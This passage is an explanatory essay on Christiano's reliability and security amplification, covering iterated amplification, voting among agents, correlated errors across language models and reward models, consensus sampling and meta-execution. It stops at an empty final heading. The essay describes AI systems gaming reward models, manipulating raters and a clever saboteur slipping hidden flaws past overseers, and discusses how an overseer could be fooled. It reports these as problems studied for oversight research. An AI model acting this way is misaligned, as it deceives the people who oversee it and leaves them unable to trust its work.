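# What became of security and reliability amplification

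## Iterated amplification and its dependence on a human overseer

Reliability amplification and security amplification are two problems in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, named both in 2016. Both concern the overseer, the person or system whose judgement supplies the signal that an AI learns from. Christiano wanted to build a very capable overseer by combining many weaker ones, starting from an ordinary human, who makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes happen by chance, and reliability amplification is the attempt to make a group of overseers fail in this way less often than its members do. Others happen every time the overseer meets a particular input, and security amplification is the attempt to make such inputs harder to find.

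Neither problem makes much sense without iterated amplification, the training scheme Christiano had in mind, which was a response to a weakness in human feedback.

### Where human approval stops working

A machine-learning system needs a measure of its performance. In Go, a program can count the score. Most useful tasks have no such program, so a person demonstrates the task or rates the system's attempts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) argued that this fails for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or understand enough of the situation to judge an attempt.

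One could wait to see how things turn out, but this is slow. A planner who wants to learn from the long-term health of transit systems gets each new data point about ten years late. In practice, developers measure something available now and hope that it tracks what they care about. Christiano and his co-authors used the example of users' reported satisfaction, which may be a decent guide to long-term benefit as long as nothing is optimising for it. A system trained to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, because the training rewards only the rating. The less the rater understands the work, the easier this becomes.

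### One round, step by step

Iterated amplification keeps the human judge but gives the judge help. Christiano and his co-authors worked through the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. Here, H is the person and X is the current AI model.

In the first step, amplification, H answers the question with help from several copies of X. H asks one copy to compare how useful the two designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to look for risks in each. H then reads the three replies and decides how to weigh them, which includes making the value judgement of how much disruption during construction a shorter wait at the bus stop is worth. Together, H and the copies should produce a somewhat better answer than one copy of X could alone.

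The second step is distillation, in which the developers train X to give the group's final answer directly, without the subquestions. If this works, X will be roughly as good as the group was, and much faster.

Then the round repeats with the improved X. The first time, H may have had to break "Compare the total cost" down into construction costs, maintenance and the effects on the landscape. Now a single copy of X can handle it, and H can work on something harder. At the start, X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. The gain per round can be small. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one, X can still learn from them.

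Ajeya Cotra's widely used summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, expresses the loop in one line of pseudocode that repeatedly replaces the model with a distilled version of the human and the model working together. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

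If the loop runs for a long time, it approaches an imaginary arrangement that Christiano called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if given the same machine, and so on without end. In 2016, Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement.

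Iterated amplification most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which also alternates two steps. A slow search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess, and then the network learns to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who won, so a bad habit loses games and further training can remove it. Iterated amplification has no such external check. Christiano and colleagues stated that what counts as a good answer is only implicit in the way H, the human overseer, combines the subanswers. Training therefore can't detect errors in H's judgement, because it uses that judgement as the standard.

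### What OpenAI tested in 2018

The 2018 experiments used five toy problems. In one, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 links. In another, it had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated dozens of times. A hard-coded algorithm played the part of H. It could split each problem into smaller ones and look up elementary facts, such as whether a link joins two nodes. Training never gave X the correct answers to the harder questions.

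X learned nearly as fast as a comparison model that was given the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The method consulted its overseer, the splitting algorithm, between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues kept this number low by training a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, then using that model in place of H to generate X's training data.

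So the loop can be stable without an external score, which had been an open question. The experiments did not test whether a person's judgement would hold up in the loop, because they used a fixed algorithm in place of the person. Unlike a person, the algorithm does not perform worse on some days than others, and nobody can persuade it to change its answers. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, Christiano and Amodei wrote that an actual human would introduce complications and that they had not used one yet.

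### How a flaw travels from round to round

With a human overseer, distillation will copy that person's flaws along with everything else. If H habitually underrates maintenance costs, X learns to underrate them too. In the next round, every copy of X that H consults gives a low estimate, and their agreement gives H less reason to doubt it. The stand-in model that predicts H's decisions can also learn the same habit.

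Flaws can also multiply, since a compound answer depends on many smaller ones. If each copy gets one subquestion in a thousand wrong, and a final answer needs ten correct subanswers with no checking, the final answer is wrong about once in a hundred. After a faithful distillation and a second round of amplification, the error rate is close to one in ten. The 2018 experiments showed a mild form of this. On the shuffling problem, the group was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than a single copy of X was one level down, because the group needed several correct answers from X.

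A round of amplification can also remove errors if H checks X's answers. In the network problem, the algorithm standing in for H asked X for the first node on the route, tested whether that node was adjacent to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. This kept that particular mistake from spreading. Real questions seldom come with such an easy test, since nobody can look up whether, for example, a forecast of passenger numbers is close to the truth.

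Alex Zhu, who wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* after long exchanges with Christiano, illustrated the obvious worry with a chain of delegation. If you ask a well-meaning assistant to oversee something, and it asks another assistant, and so on, the hundredth assistant will be working from a badly distorted version of what you care about. Zhu accepted that this would happen by default. Christiano, who endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views, was counting on corrigibility to survive each round, though he did not expect the overseer's wishes to be passed on intact.

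"Corrigibility" often refers to narrow behaviour, such as an AI letting people switch it off. Christiano used the word much more broadly in *Corrigibility*, an essay of June 2017. A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps its operators find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, and stay informed and in control. For a system that only exchanges text with someone, this means cooperating by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

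Corrigibility would survive when other properties drift because an assistant with a slightly wrong picture of the overseer's wishes can still work out that the overseer would want the picture corrected. When it helps to build a successor, it therefore aims at what the overseer wants rather than at its own imperfect picture. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because small slips lead back towards the path. No round has to be exact, provided it leaves the group corrigible enough to keep correcting itself.

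That proviso matters a great deal. Christiano conceded in the same essay that learned corrigibility can itself fail to be reliable, so it can't adequately protect against reliability failures. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, he would have been far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility had turned out to be unsafe to learn or not robust. A group can also behave badly even when its members are good. Zhu imagined a group of agents whose operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One part of the group proposes increasing views as a subgoal, another part pursues it competently without knowing its purpose, and the view count rises because someone counts each view three times.

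Zhu also warned against reading the plan as pure imitation. Imitation alone would lose too many details over a hundred rounds, so Christiano meant to add training by reward, with the amplified group inspecting the new model's reasoning at random and punishing anything subversive. This helps only if the inspectors are sound. Training by reward also arguably makes an overseer's weak spots more dangerous, because it rewards the model for whatever wins approval, which may include misleading answers, whereas a model that only imitates its overseer has no particular tendency to seek out those weak spots.

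### Bad days and bad arguments

The ravine analogy covers small errors, but a big enough failure throws the group out of the ravine. Christiano thought this could happen in two quite different ways. In *Universality and security amplification*, he gave an example of each, with himself as the overseer and many copies of him working together.

The first is that a person may have a bad day. He supposed that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification aims to combine such people into a group that gives in to the urge on, say, one day in a billion. He thought this was probably possible because a large group of sufficiently reliable people is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member at a time. The others can outvote a single bad member, and if lapses are independent, two given members will both lapse on only one day in a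 trillion.

The second is the bad argument. A copy of Christiano might read a clever argument for sabotaging the project and act on it. Ten copies shown the same argument would all do the same, so a vote among them would be worthless. Christiano called any such input an attack, which he defined as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively. Even an argument that nobody designed, and that turns up halfway through a long chain of subquestions, counts as an attack if it has this effect. He proposed to defend against attacks by cutting questions into pieces so small that no single copy reads enough to be misled.

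Distillation also affects the two flaws differently. A model that learns to predict H may well not reproduce a lapse that occurs once in a million days, since the lapse hardly appears in the data. But if H responds consistently to a certain kind of argument, the model will tend to learn that response as part of H's regular behavior. People rarely meet such arguments in ordinary life, but a system that puts an enormous number of questions to its overseers will come across inputs that no individual would meet in a lifetime.

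Researchers have largely stopped using the names reliability amplification and security amplification, although the people who supply training signals are as fallible as they were in 2016. Later work may have answered the worries about the overseer, researchers may have set them aside unsolved, or AI training may have changed so much that they no longer apply. The explanation may differ from one worry to another.

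## Reliability amplification: reducing failures that happen by chance

A group of fallible agents fails more often than its members do unless something corrects their mistakes. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter on Christiano's scheme, gives the example of a group that relies on ten agents, each of which misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. If one failure spoils the result, the group fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Each further round of amplification raises the failure rate again.

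In a post of 20 October 2016, Christiano proposed making the group more reliable by adding a step between the rounds that make it more capable. In this step, several copies of an agent work on the same decision and vote.

### Christiano's definition

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines how an agent responds to what it observes. Christiano described an agent as ε-close to a benign policy when the total variation distance between the two is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.01, the probability that the agent behaves in any given way is at most one percentage point higher than under the benign policy.

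He also gave a cruder model that is easier to work with. You draw a policy at random, and it is good with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. Chance affects only which policy you draw. A good policy behaves well on every possible input, while an adversarial one can behave arbitrarily badly.

Reliability amplification uses an agent A that is ε-close to benign to build an agent A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies of A, and anything else available, as long as A⁺ responds within a set time, such as a day.

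### A vote among three agents

Christiano's method draws three agents. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then marks the proposals it approves of. The method picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are good, so is the action. If two or more are bad, the vote is lost, but for ε = 1 per cent this happens only 0.03 per cent of the time (3ε² − 2ε³). Nearly 3 per cent of draws contain one bad agent and two good ones. Choosing at random among their three proposals would pick the bad one a third of the time, which would bring the failure rate back to about 1 per cent. The vote therefore helps only if the good agents can tell good proposals from bad ones better than chance.

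If two good agents can always defeat a bad one, a trio fails only 0.03 per cent of the time. Replacing the ten single agents with ten such trios lowers the overall failure rate from 9.6 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. This also assumes that the three draws are independent and that a trio can do the work of the agent it replaces.

Christiano allowed for good agents that sometimes misjudge proposals. If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten when one of the three agents is bad, a single vote cuts the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 0.32 per cent, and a vote among three such trios cuts it to about 0.1 per cent. This tenfold improvement takes nine agents, whereas three agents who judge perfectly would give a thirtyfold improvement.

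He added the vote to his code for ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification, and changed the label on one item in his list of known problems from "FIXME: will fail" to "TODO: needs improvement".

### Plans that only one agent knows

Most work takes more than one decision, and voting on each decision separately can fail even when every agent is good. Suppose three planners are improving a city's transport. Each has a different network in mind, so each proposes a different first station. Whichever station wins, only the planner who proposed it knows the rest of the plan. If that planner later fails, the other two can't take over, so after a single vote the group depends entirely on one agent.

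Christiano responded by assuming a stronger ability. The group must be able to write a shared version of any private state an agent could build up, meaning the plans and notes it carries from step to step, and the shared version must do the same job. It would also be enough if any two agents could do this, provided the third could arbitrate between them after a later failure. This is a strong assumption, and he didn't show how to achieve it.

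### What a vote costs

Agents that spend part of their day arguing over proposals have less time to think about their own, so voting makes the group less capable as well as more reliable. A round of capability amplification makes the group more capable but less reliable. Christiano hoped that some mixture of the two would improve both, and he stated the condition under which it would.

Let a vote divide the failure rate by R and cost an amount of capability Δ. Let a round of capability amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and gain Δ′. After a rounds of amplification and b votes, capability has changed by aΔ′ − bΔ, and the failure rate by a factor of R′ᵃ/Rᵇ. To gain on both counts, the group needs

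aΔ′ > bΔ and a log R′ < b log R.

The first inequality says that b/a must be smaller than Δ′/Δ, and the second that it must be larger than log R′/log R. A suitable mixture exists only if there is room between these two bounds, which rearranges to

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

So amplification has to gain more capability for each tenfold loss of reliability than voting loses for each tenfold improvement. In the ten-agent example, R′ is about 10. If the judges are perfect, R is about 33, and a vote can lose up to one and a half times the capability that a round of amplification gains. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, R is only about 3, and a vote must lose less than half as much capability as a round gains.

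If voting squares the failure rate, up to a constant factor, the scheme almost has to work when the initial failure rate is low enough. Suppose it takes three rounds of amplification to make up for the capability lost in one vote. The vote turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε², and the three rounds together multiply that by 1,000, giving 3,000ε². The failure rate therefore falls over a full cycle whenever ε starts below 1 in 3,000. Christiano expected voting to reduce failures less than this with real agents, since good agents will not always agree or spot a bad proposal. The reliability of the human and of the training method also limits how low the failure rate can go. He called the general condition for the scheme to work "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing", and warned that without reliability amplification, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

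That warning applied to training by imitation, alone or mixed with reward, where a model copies its overseer's lapses. If the overseer only gives rewards, averaging provides some protection. An overseer who fails 1 per cent of the time shifts the average reward by only 0.01, so the model should still learn to avoid very bad actions. Averaging does not help when the overseer makes the same mistake every time. Developers now rely heavily on rewards to train language models, which is probably one reason few people felt the need for a separate reliability step.

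Christiano also funded a researcher to test directly whether the step was needed. The researcher set out to add overseer failures to the code from the 2018 experiments, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. He had run only initial experiments on small models when he left alignment research in 2020.

### Limits that Christiano named

Computers have long handled random faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. That works because every uncorrupted run gives the same answer, but an open-ended question may have many good answers. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the agent with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, they can't tell the bad answer from the others, and no amount of voting gets the failure rate below 1 per cent.

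He also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A group of two friendly humans and one malicious superintelligence is unsafe under any voting rule. Even if the humans block every openly bad proposal, the superintelligence can cast the deciding vote between their own two proposals and choose the one with a flaw they have missed. Voting can then increase the risk, because if each agent has a 1 per cent chance (ε) of being bad, a group of three has an almost 3 per cent chance of containing at least one bad agent.

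### Three copies of the same agent

When the post reappeared on an online forum in early 2019, one reader objected that the method relies on independent results, so combining three identical agents wouldn't help. Christiano agreed. He replied that his definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs, so an agent that is good on most inputs and bad on a few doesn't count as benign. He had already left inputs that make every copy fail to security amplification.

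The reply is consistent, but it means reliability amplification covers much less than its name suggests. Even a little dependence between agents makes voting much less effective. Suppose each of three agents still fails 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a common cause that makes all three fail at once. The trio then fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times the rate for independent agents, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent.

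Another commenter pointed out that voting makes things worse on questions an agent usually gets wrong. If an agent is wrong 90% of the time, a majority vote of three such agents is wrong about 97% of the time. The same commenter asked where failures that don't depend on the input would come from. Christiano planned to start with agents that see only small, safe inputs, and such agents should never fail.

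A human overseer might fail by chance because of a bad day. Chance is more literal in language models, which pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. *Iterated Amplification*, which cites Christiano's work of 2016, explains reliability amplification with three instances of one language model voting on a patient's diagnosis, the arrangement the first reader objected to. Voting protects the patient from an unlucky sample, but it does little if the model has learned to misread the disease, because copies of a model share every weakness that training gave them.

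### Reward models that share mistakes

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually replace the human rater with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The reward model is then the overseer, and the language model is rewarded for exploiting its errors. An obvious defence is to combine several reward models, which resembles the 2016 vote. The researchers who tried this were working on reward hacking, not amplification.

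Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of such an ensemble need to differ. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

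On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed more on less familiar material. When two models with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both in summarising Reddit posts and in dialogue with an assistant.

Ensembles of five reward models beat single ones, and they did better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the independence objection, since reward models with the same pretraining are much closer to being copies. But all the members of an ensemble shared some errors, and training exploited those. Models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants used formulaic layouts.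 In one case, every reward model in the ensemble approved a long-winded reply that did not answer the user.

### Do different language models fail differently?

A group could instead draw its voters from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much variety this adds. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

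When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. More worryingly, so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

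Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared flaw in the models. Some questions have a particularly tempting wrong option, and some answer keys are wrong. Good models get the easy questions right, so these questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors. The cause hardly matters for a vote, because voters who agree on a wrong answer can outvote those who are right.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they are independent. Their measure therefore divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It also uses the probabilities a model gives to each option,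 so two models that narrowly disagree still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation shrank once they controlled for accuracy, but it remained significant for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. So when one model checks another, it is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

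All the models in these two studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages have surely changed since. But if the relation with accuracy still holds, using better models makes each voter more reliable and the voters less independent of each other.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has nonetheless had one major success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that errs on 1 per cent of moves would be expected to make its first mistake after about a hundred.

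Their system asked a separate instance of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. The instance saw the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the position that would result. The system kept asking new instances until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies are the same (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

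1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

This formula explains how such a small model could complete the task. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a lead of three, the chance of finishing all the moves without an error is about one in three. A lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided p is above one half. The actual run used a lead of three and made no errors.

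The puzzle avoids most of the difficulties that worried Christiano. Under the prescribed strategy each position has one correct next move, so the copies don't have to settle on one of several good answers. Private state isn't a problem, because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know. No agent is trying to win the vote for a bad move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say that they were testing whether agents could execute a known plan, leaving the invention of plans to later work. They cite nothing by Christiano and drew instead on error correction in computing and the mathematics of gambling, so their work only resembles reliability amplification.

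*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of error correction between agents, also treats the million-step result as matching its own theory in structure but relying on a different mechanism. It excludes debate between language models in general, because the models' messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Christiano's three agents talk before they vote, so they would also fall outside the theory.

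Even on this puzzle, errors were not fully independent. A preliminary check ran 10,000 moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. This could rule out only strong dependence, because if one move in a thousand goes wrong, independent runs would produce only 0.01 such coincidences on average. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independence predicts, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted, both signs of faulty reasoning, removed many of these coincidences. Meyerson and colleagues still call correlated errors an open problem, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

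On harder questions the most common answer is often wrong, and extra votes then make it more likely to win, as the 2019 commenter had said. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a study of voting with a fixed number of samples, examines how recurring wrong answers affect the result. It cites a 2026 paper by Utkarsh Bahuguna, which reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

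### Checking answers that need not match

Agents can also vote on whether a single answer is acceptable, so their own answers do not need to match. Watts and Sokol presented such a scheme at a workshop in August 2026, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model writes an answer, and several identical checkers each approve or reject it. If too few approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. This is similar to Christiano's approval vote.

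In their first test, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem and then received a scripted reply insisting on a wrong answer. It accepted the wrong answer or failed in some other way 62 per cent of the time. When at least four of six checkers had to approve an answer, the failure rate among accepted answers was 15.6 per cent, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second test, a deceptive prompt got a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 to reveal a password 22 per cent of the time, and checking cut this to 3.2 per cent.

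So combining identical copies can help after all, if their mistakes are partly random. In the maths test, a checker approved 73 per cent of good answers and 21 per cent of bad ones. Repeated votes magnify a gap like that, much as Christiano hoped. This can work even with thousands of acceptable answers, so it handles his case of the 99 good ones, as long as the checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one.

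Watts and Sokol estimate that reducing failures on the maths problem to one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from at most 100 answers to one problem. A rare bad answer that most checkers like would probably not have appeared in that sample, but with enough voting it would account for most of the remaining failures. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can rule out such an answer when there are so many possible answers.

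### One good model among bad ones

The remaining problem is a bad agent that is cleverer than the rest. Adam Kalai of OpenAI has worked with cryptographers on a method that removes persuasion from the process. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) describes the method, which in its simplest version uses two models. Software can look up how likely each model was to produce a given output, whereas a person can't say how likely they were to draw a particular picture of a cat. If one model assigns an output a far higher probability than the other does, something may be wrong with the first model. The algorithm either returns an output from one of the models or abstains.

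The guarantee covers any set of unsafe outputs, including ones that nobody could recognise as unsafe. The chance of returning an unsafe output is at most a fixed multiple of the chance that the safer of the two models would have produced one. Even a highly capable saboteur therefore gains little by hiding a flaw in code, because the safer model would almost never have written that code. Nobody has to find the flaw or be persuaded that it exists. The saboteur can still make the safer model's rare mistakes more likely, but only up to the same multiple.

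The drawback of this method is that it sometimes abstains. How often depends on the statistical distance between the models (the total variation distance in Christiano's definition). The method always abstains if two models never produce the same output, and never abstains if they are identical, though identical models add no protection. Christiano's example of the 99 good answers is a milder problem here, because when models spread their probability over different good answers, the method often abstains but doesn't output the bad answer instead.

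Kalai said that today's models might give in to a jailbreak 5 per cent of the time, and that a guarantee allowing ten times that rate would be no protection. The method suits harms that a good model would almost never cause, such as hidden messages or deliberate back doors. A version for larger groups works as long as fewer than half of the models are bad. Kalai took this condition, an honest majority, from cryptography, and said he did not know where the good models would come from.

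## Security amplification: making bad inputs harder to find

An honest majority does not protect against a message that misleads all the honest members. Christiano wrote about this problem on 26 October 2016, six days after his post on reliability. He wanted to combine copies of an agent into a group that is harder to mislead than any single copy, without first identifying which messages are dangerous.

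He assumed that any human overseer has many weak points. Some are familiar, such as being open to trickery and threats. Others may be odder, such as a fault in the software that presents the questions, or a string of words that happens to affect the overseer strangely. An AI trained on the overseer's judgement will probably exploit or inherit some of these weaknesses.

### Measuring security by the effort of an attack

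Christiano preferred to measure an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it fail, rather than simply by the share of inputs that do. Two agents may each fail on one message in a trillion, but if one agent's bad messages all follow a pattern that an attacker could quickly guess, that agent is far less secure. A bad input hardly matters if finding it would take more work than anyone could ever do.

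In his definition, the builder starts with an agent A that responds in a second, and may run many copies of A for a day to make a more secure agent, A⁺. Bad inputs must be significantly harder to find for A⁺ than for A. He defined "bad" inputs loosely, as roughly those that make the agent fail to do even approximately what people want. Difficulty has no single scale, because a psychologist and a fast computer would find different attacks, so he required only that it increase by some reasonable measure.

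The difficulty of an attack has to multiply with each round of amplification, though. Suppose an attack on the original agent takes an hour. If each round adds an hour, an attack takes 21 hours after twenty rounds, but if each round doubles the time, it takes about 120 years.

The method also needs a reasonably secure agent to start with, because an agent that fails on a noticeable share of random inputs probably can't be made secure. Christiano thought humans were secure enough because other humans can't reliably exploit them. Researchers have since tested that claim in experiments on persuasion.

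Rounds of security amplification would alternate with distillation, though the models need not become more capable. This process removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. Training also introduces vulnerabilities, which Christiano left to other methods.

He wanted to use a secure overseer to rate the plans an AI considers. An AI that searches through millions of plans for the one its overseer rates highest will tend to pick a plan that fools the overseer, if it can find one. The search would be safer if the overseer were very hard to fool, even if it were not especially clever.

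### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method was meta-execution, which answers a question through many small steps so that no single worker sees the whole input or the whole line of reasoning. The workers are copies of one agent, which could be a person. They exchange messages made of a little text and some pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for another message or worker, and a worker can pass it on without looking at what it stands for.

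Suppose a worker receives the question "Does report x contradict report y?", where x and y are pointers to two long documents. The worker asks a copy of itself for the main claims in x, and the copy replies "The main claims are in list z", where z is another pointer. The worker then asks another copy whether the first claim in z conflicts with anything in y, and does the same for each remaining claim. It can then answer yes or no without having read a sentence of either report.

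A worker can open a pointer, create a new worker, send a message and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a worker who asks for help has to hand over part of what is left. Nothing is overwritten. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps a copy of the worker from before the question, so the next question can go to a copy that never saw the first. Software extracts the final answer by asking simple questions, such as what its first character is, which can all be reduced to yes-or-no questions if necessary.

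Some worker still has to read each small piece of the original input, but every other message depends on the workers as well as on the input. An attacker may control the input, but the workers decide how to represent it, and they try not to write anything they might mishandle. Christiano hoped this would force an attacker to do extra work.

He did not claim to have shown that it would work. His biggest doubt was whether agents could do useful work this way while remaining cooperative. If they could, he wanted researchers either to convince themselves that security improves or to find an obstruction, meaning a type of vulnerability that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round. He considered three possible obstructions.

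### A magic phrase

In the first case, A fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano made this case harder by supposing that A fails as soon as it thinks of the phrase. If A receives the letters one at a time, it might get as far as "not playing so", guess that the last word is "solitaire", and fail.

A very capable group might discover the phrase and filter it out, but he didn't accept this as a solution. The defence has to work for weak agents too, and against attackers who are cleverer than the defenders.

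In meta-execution, no worker receives the whole sentence. One worker learns only that there is a string whose characters are in list x. It has the string split into words, and a separate copy of A sees each word and can answer questions about it. Other workers assemble the meaning, for instance as the claim that somebody lacks a certain property, with one pointer to the property and another to the activity involved. The group might thus understand the sentence without any worker reading or imagining its three words in a row.

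The phrase could still turn up in a message that one worker writes to another. If the workers phrase their messages partly at random, an attacker will find it hard to make them produce a particular unusual phrase. The attacker used to need only to say the phrase, but now has to create a situation in which the workers are likely to say it themselves. If they occasionally say it by accident, voting can deal with that random failure. This would not help with a phrase as common as "one more", but Christiano thought an agent with that weakness was not secure enough to start with.

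Reading a thousand-word message one word at a time seems very slow, but he expected repeated rounds to solve this. The group splits the message into sentences at one level and the sentences into words at another, so nobody has to do all the splitting at once.

### An argument that convinces at every level

Christiano's second case is an agent whose beliefs reliably become more accurate when it hears arguments from humans, but which might be convinced by bad arguments from something much cleverer. Careful handling of words doesn't help against a bad argument, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound.

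Here, the group has to evaluate the argument in the abstract. A worker receives the question "Does conclusion x follow from premises a and b?", with x, a and b all hidden behind pointers, and has to work out how to answer questions of that form. Christiano believed that people could find procedures that were at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and also more accurate. He thought that experiments would be needed to test this.

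He also needed to say what makes an argument *unreasonably* convincing. If you learn that you will hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe its conclusion, you may as well believe the conclusion now. But if you see a full account of how you will be persuaded and think you shouldn't be, something is wrong with your evaluation. The group can therefore review its own reasoning by checking whether the steps it took justify the conclusion.

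A bad argument can pass this review in two ways. A worker may wrongly accept that x follows from a and b because something inside that step is misleading. Another round can then split the step into smaller ones. Or every step may look fine, and the reviewer may wrongly think that together they justify the conclusion. Someone can review the review, but they may be misled too.

At the extreme, an argument might convince the group at every level of review. Christiano called this a fixed point and recognised that it would obstruct security amplification, because attacking the group would never be harder than finding that argument, no matter how many rounds of amplification the group went through.

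He found it very hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property. He also wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as unreasonably convincing, since the group would be accepting it for reasons its members endorsed.

A false belief could survive every level of review if it is consistent with everything else an overseer believes. Suppose a gambler thinks black is due after a long run of red. If you ask the gambler to review this reasoning, the gambler will approve it, and then approve the approval. Splitting the question may help, because the gambler probably also agrees that past spins don't affect the next one, which contradicts the first belief. But this works only because the gambler already holds that sound belief.

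### A broken intuition

In the third case, reasoning reaches a question that people answer by intuition. They can answer it in twenty seconds but can't say how, so it can't be split into smaller questions. Most of these intuitions may be right, but a few may be wildly wrong. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on an intuition like that.

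The group can't look inside the intuition, but it can use it carefully. It can ask the same question in many random variations, in case one particular wording causes the trouble. It can examine the question abstractly for signs that intuition is unreliable here, and compare the answers to a range of similar questions. It can also treat a worker's reaction as evidence rather than proof. If a thought experiment makes a worker feel that some action is extraordinarily important, that feeling is a reason to take the action seriously, but it may not be enough to justify the action.

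If an intuition passed all these tests, Christiano again doubted there were clear grounds for calling it a vulnerability. As in the gambler's case, varying the question won't reveal an intuition that is wrong in the same way every time.

Christiano admitted that all three discussions were vague, but researchers could test the ideas without waiting for better AI, because people can play the workers. One experiment would compare decisions made through meta-execution with ordinary decisions. Another would test whether a person could make decisions abstractly without encountering a chosen simple idea, even when the inputs were designed to bring it up. Christiano had spent part of the previous summer trying meta-execution for a programming project called dwimmer. That work made him more optimistic about claims like these, but he reported no test against an attacker.

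### Five things to show

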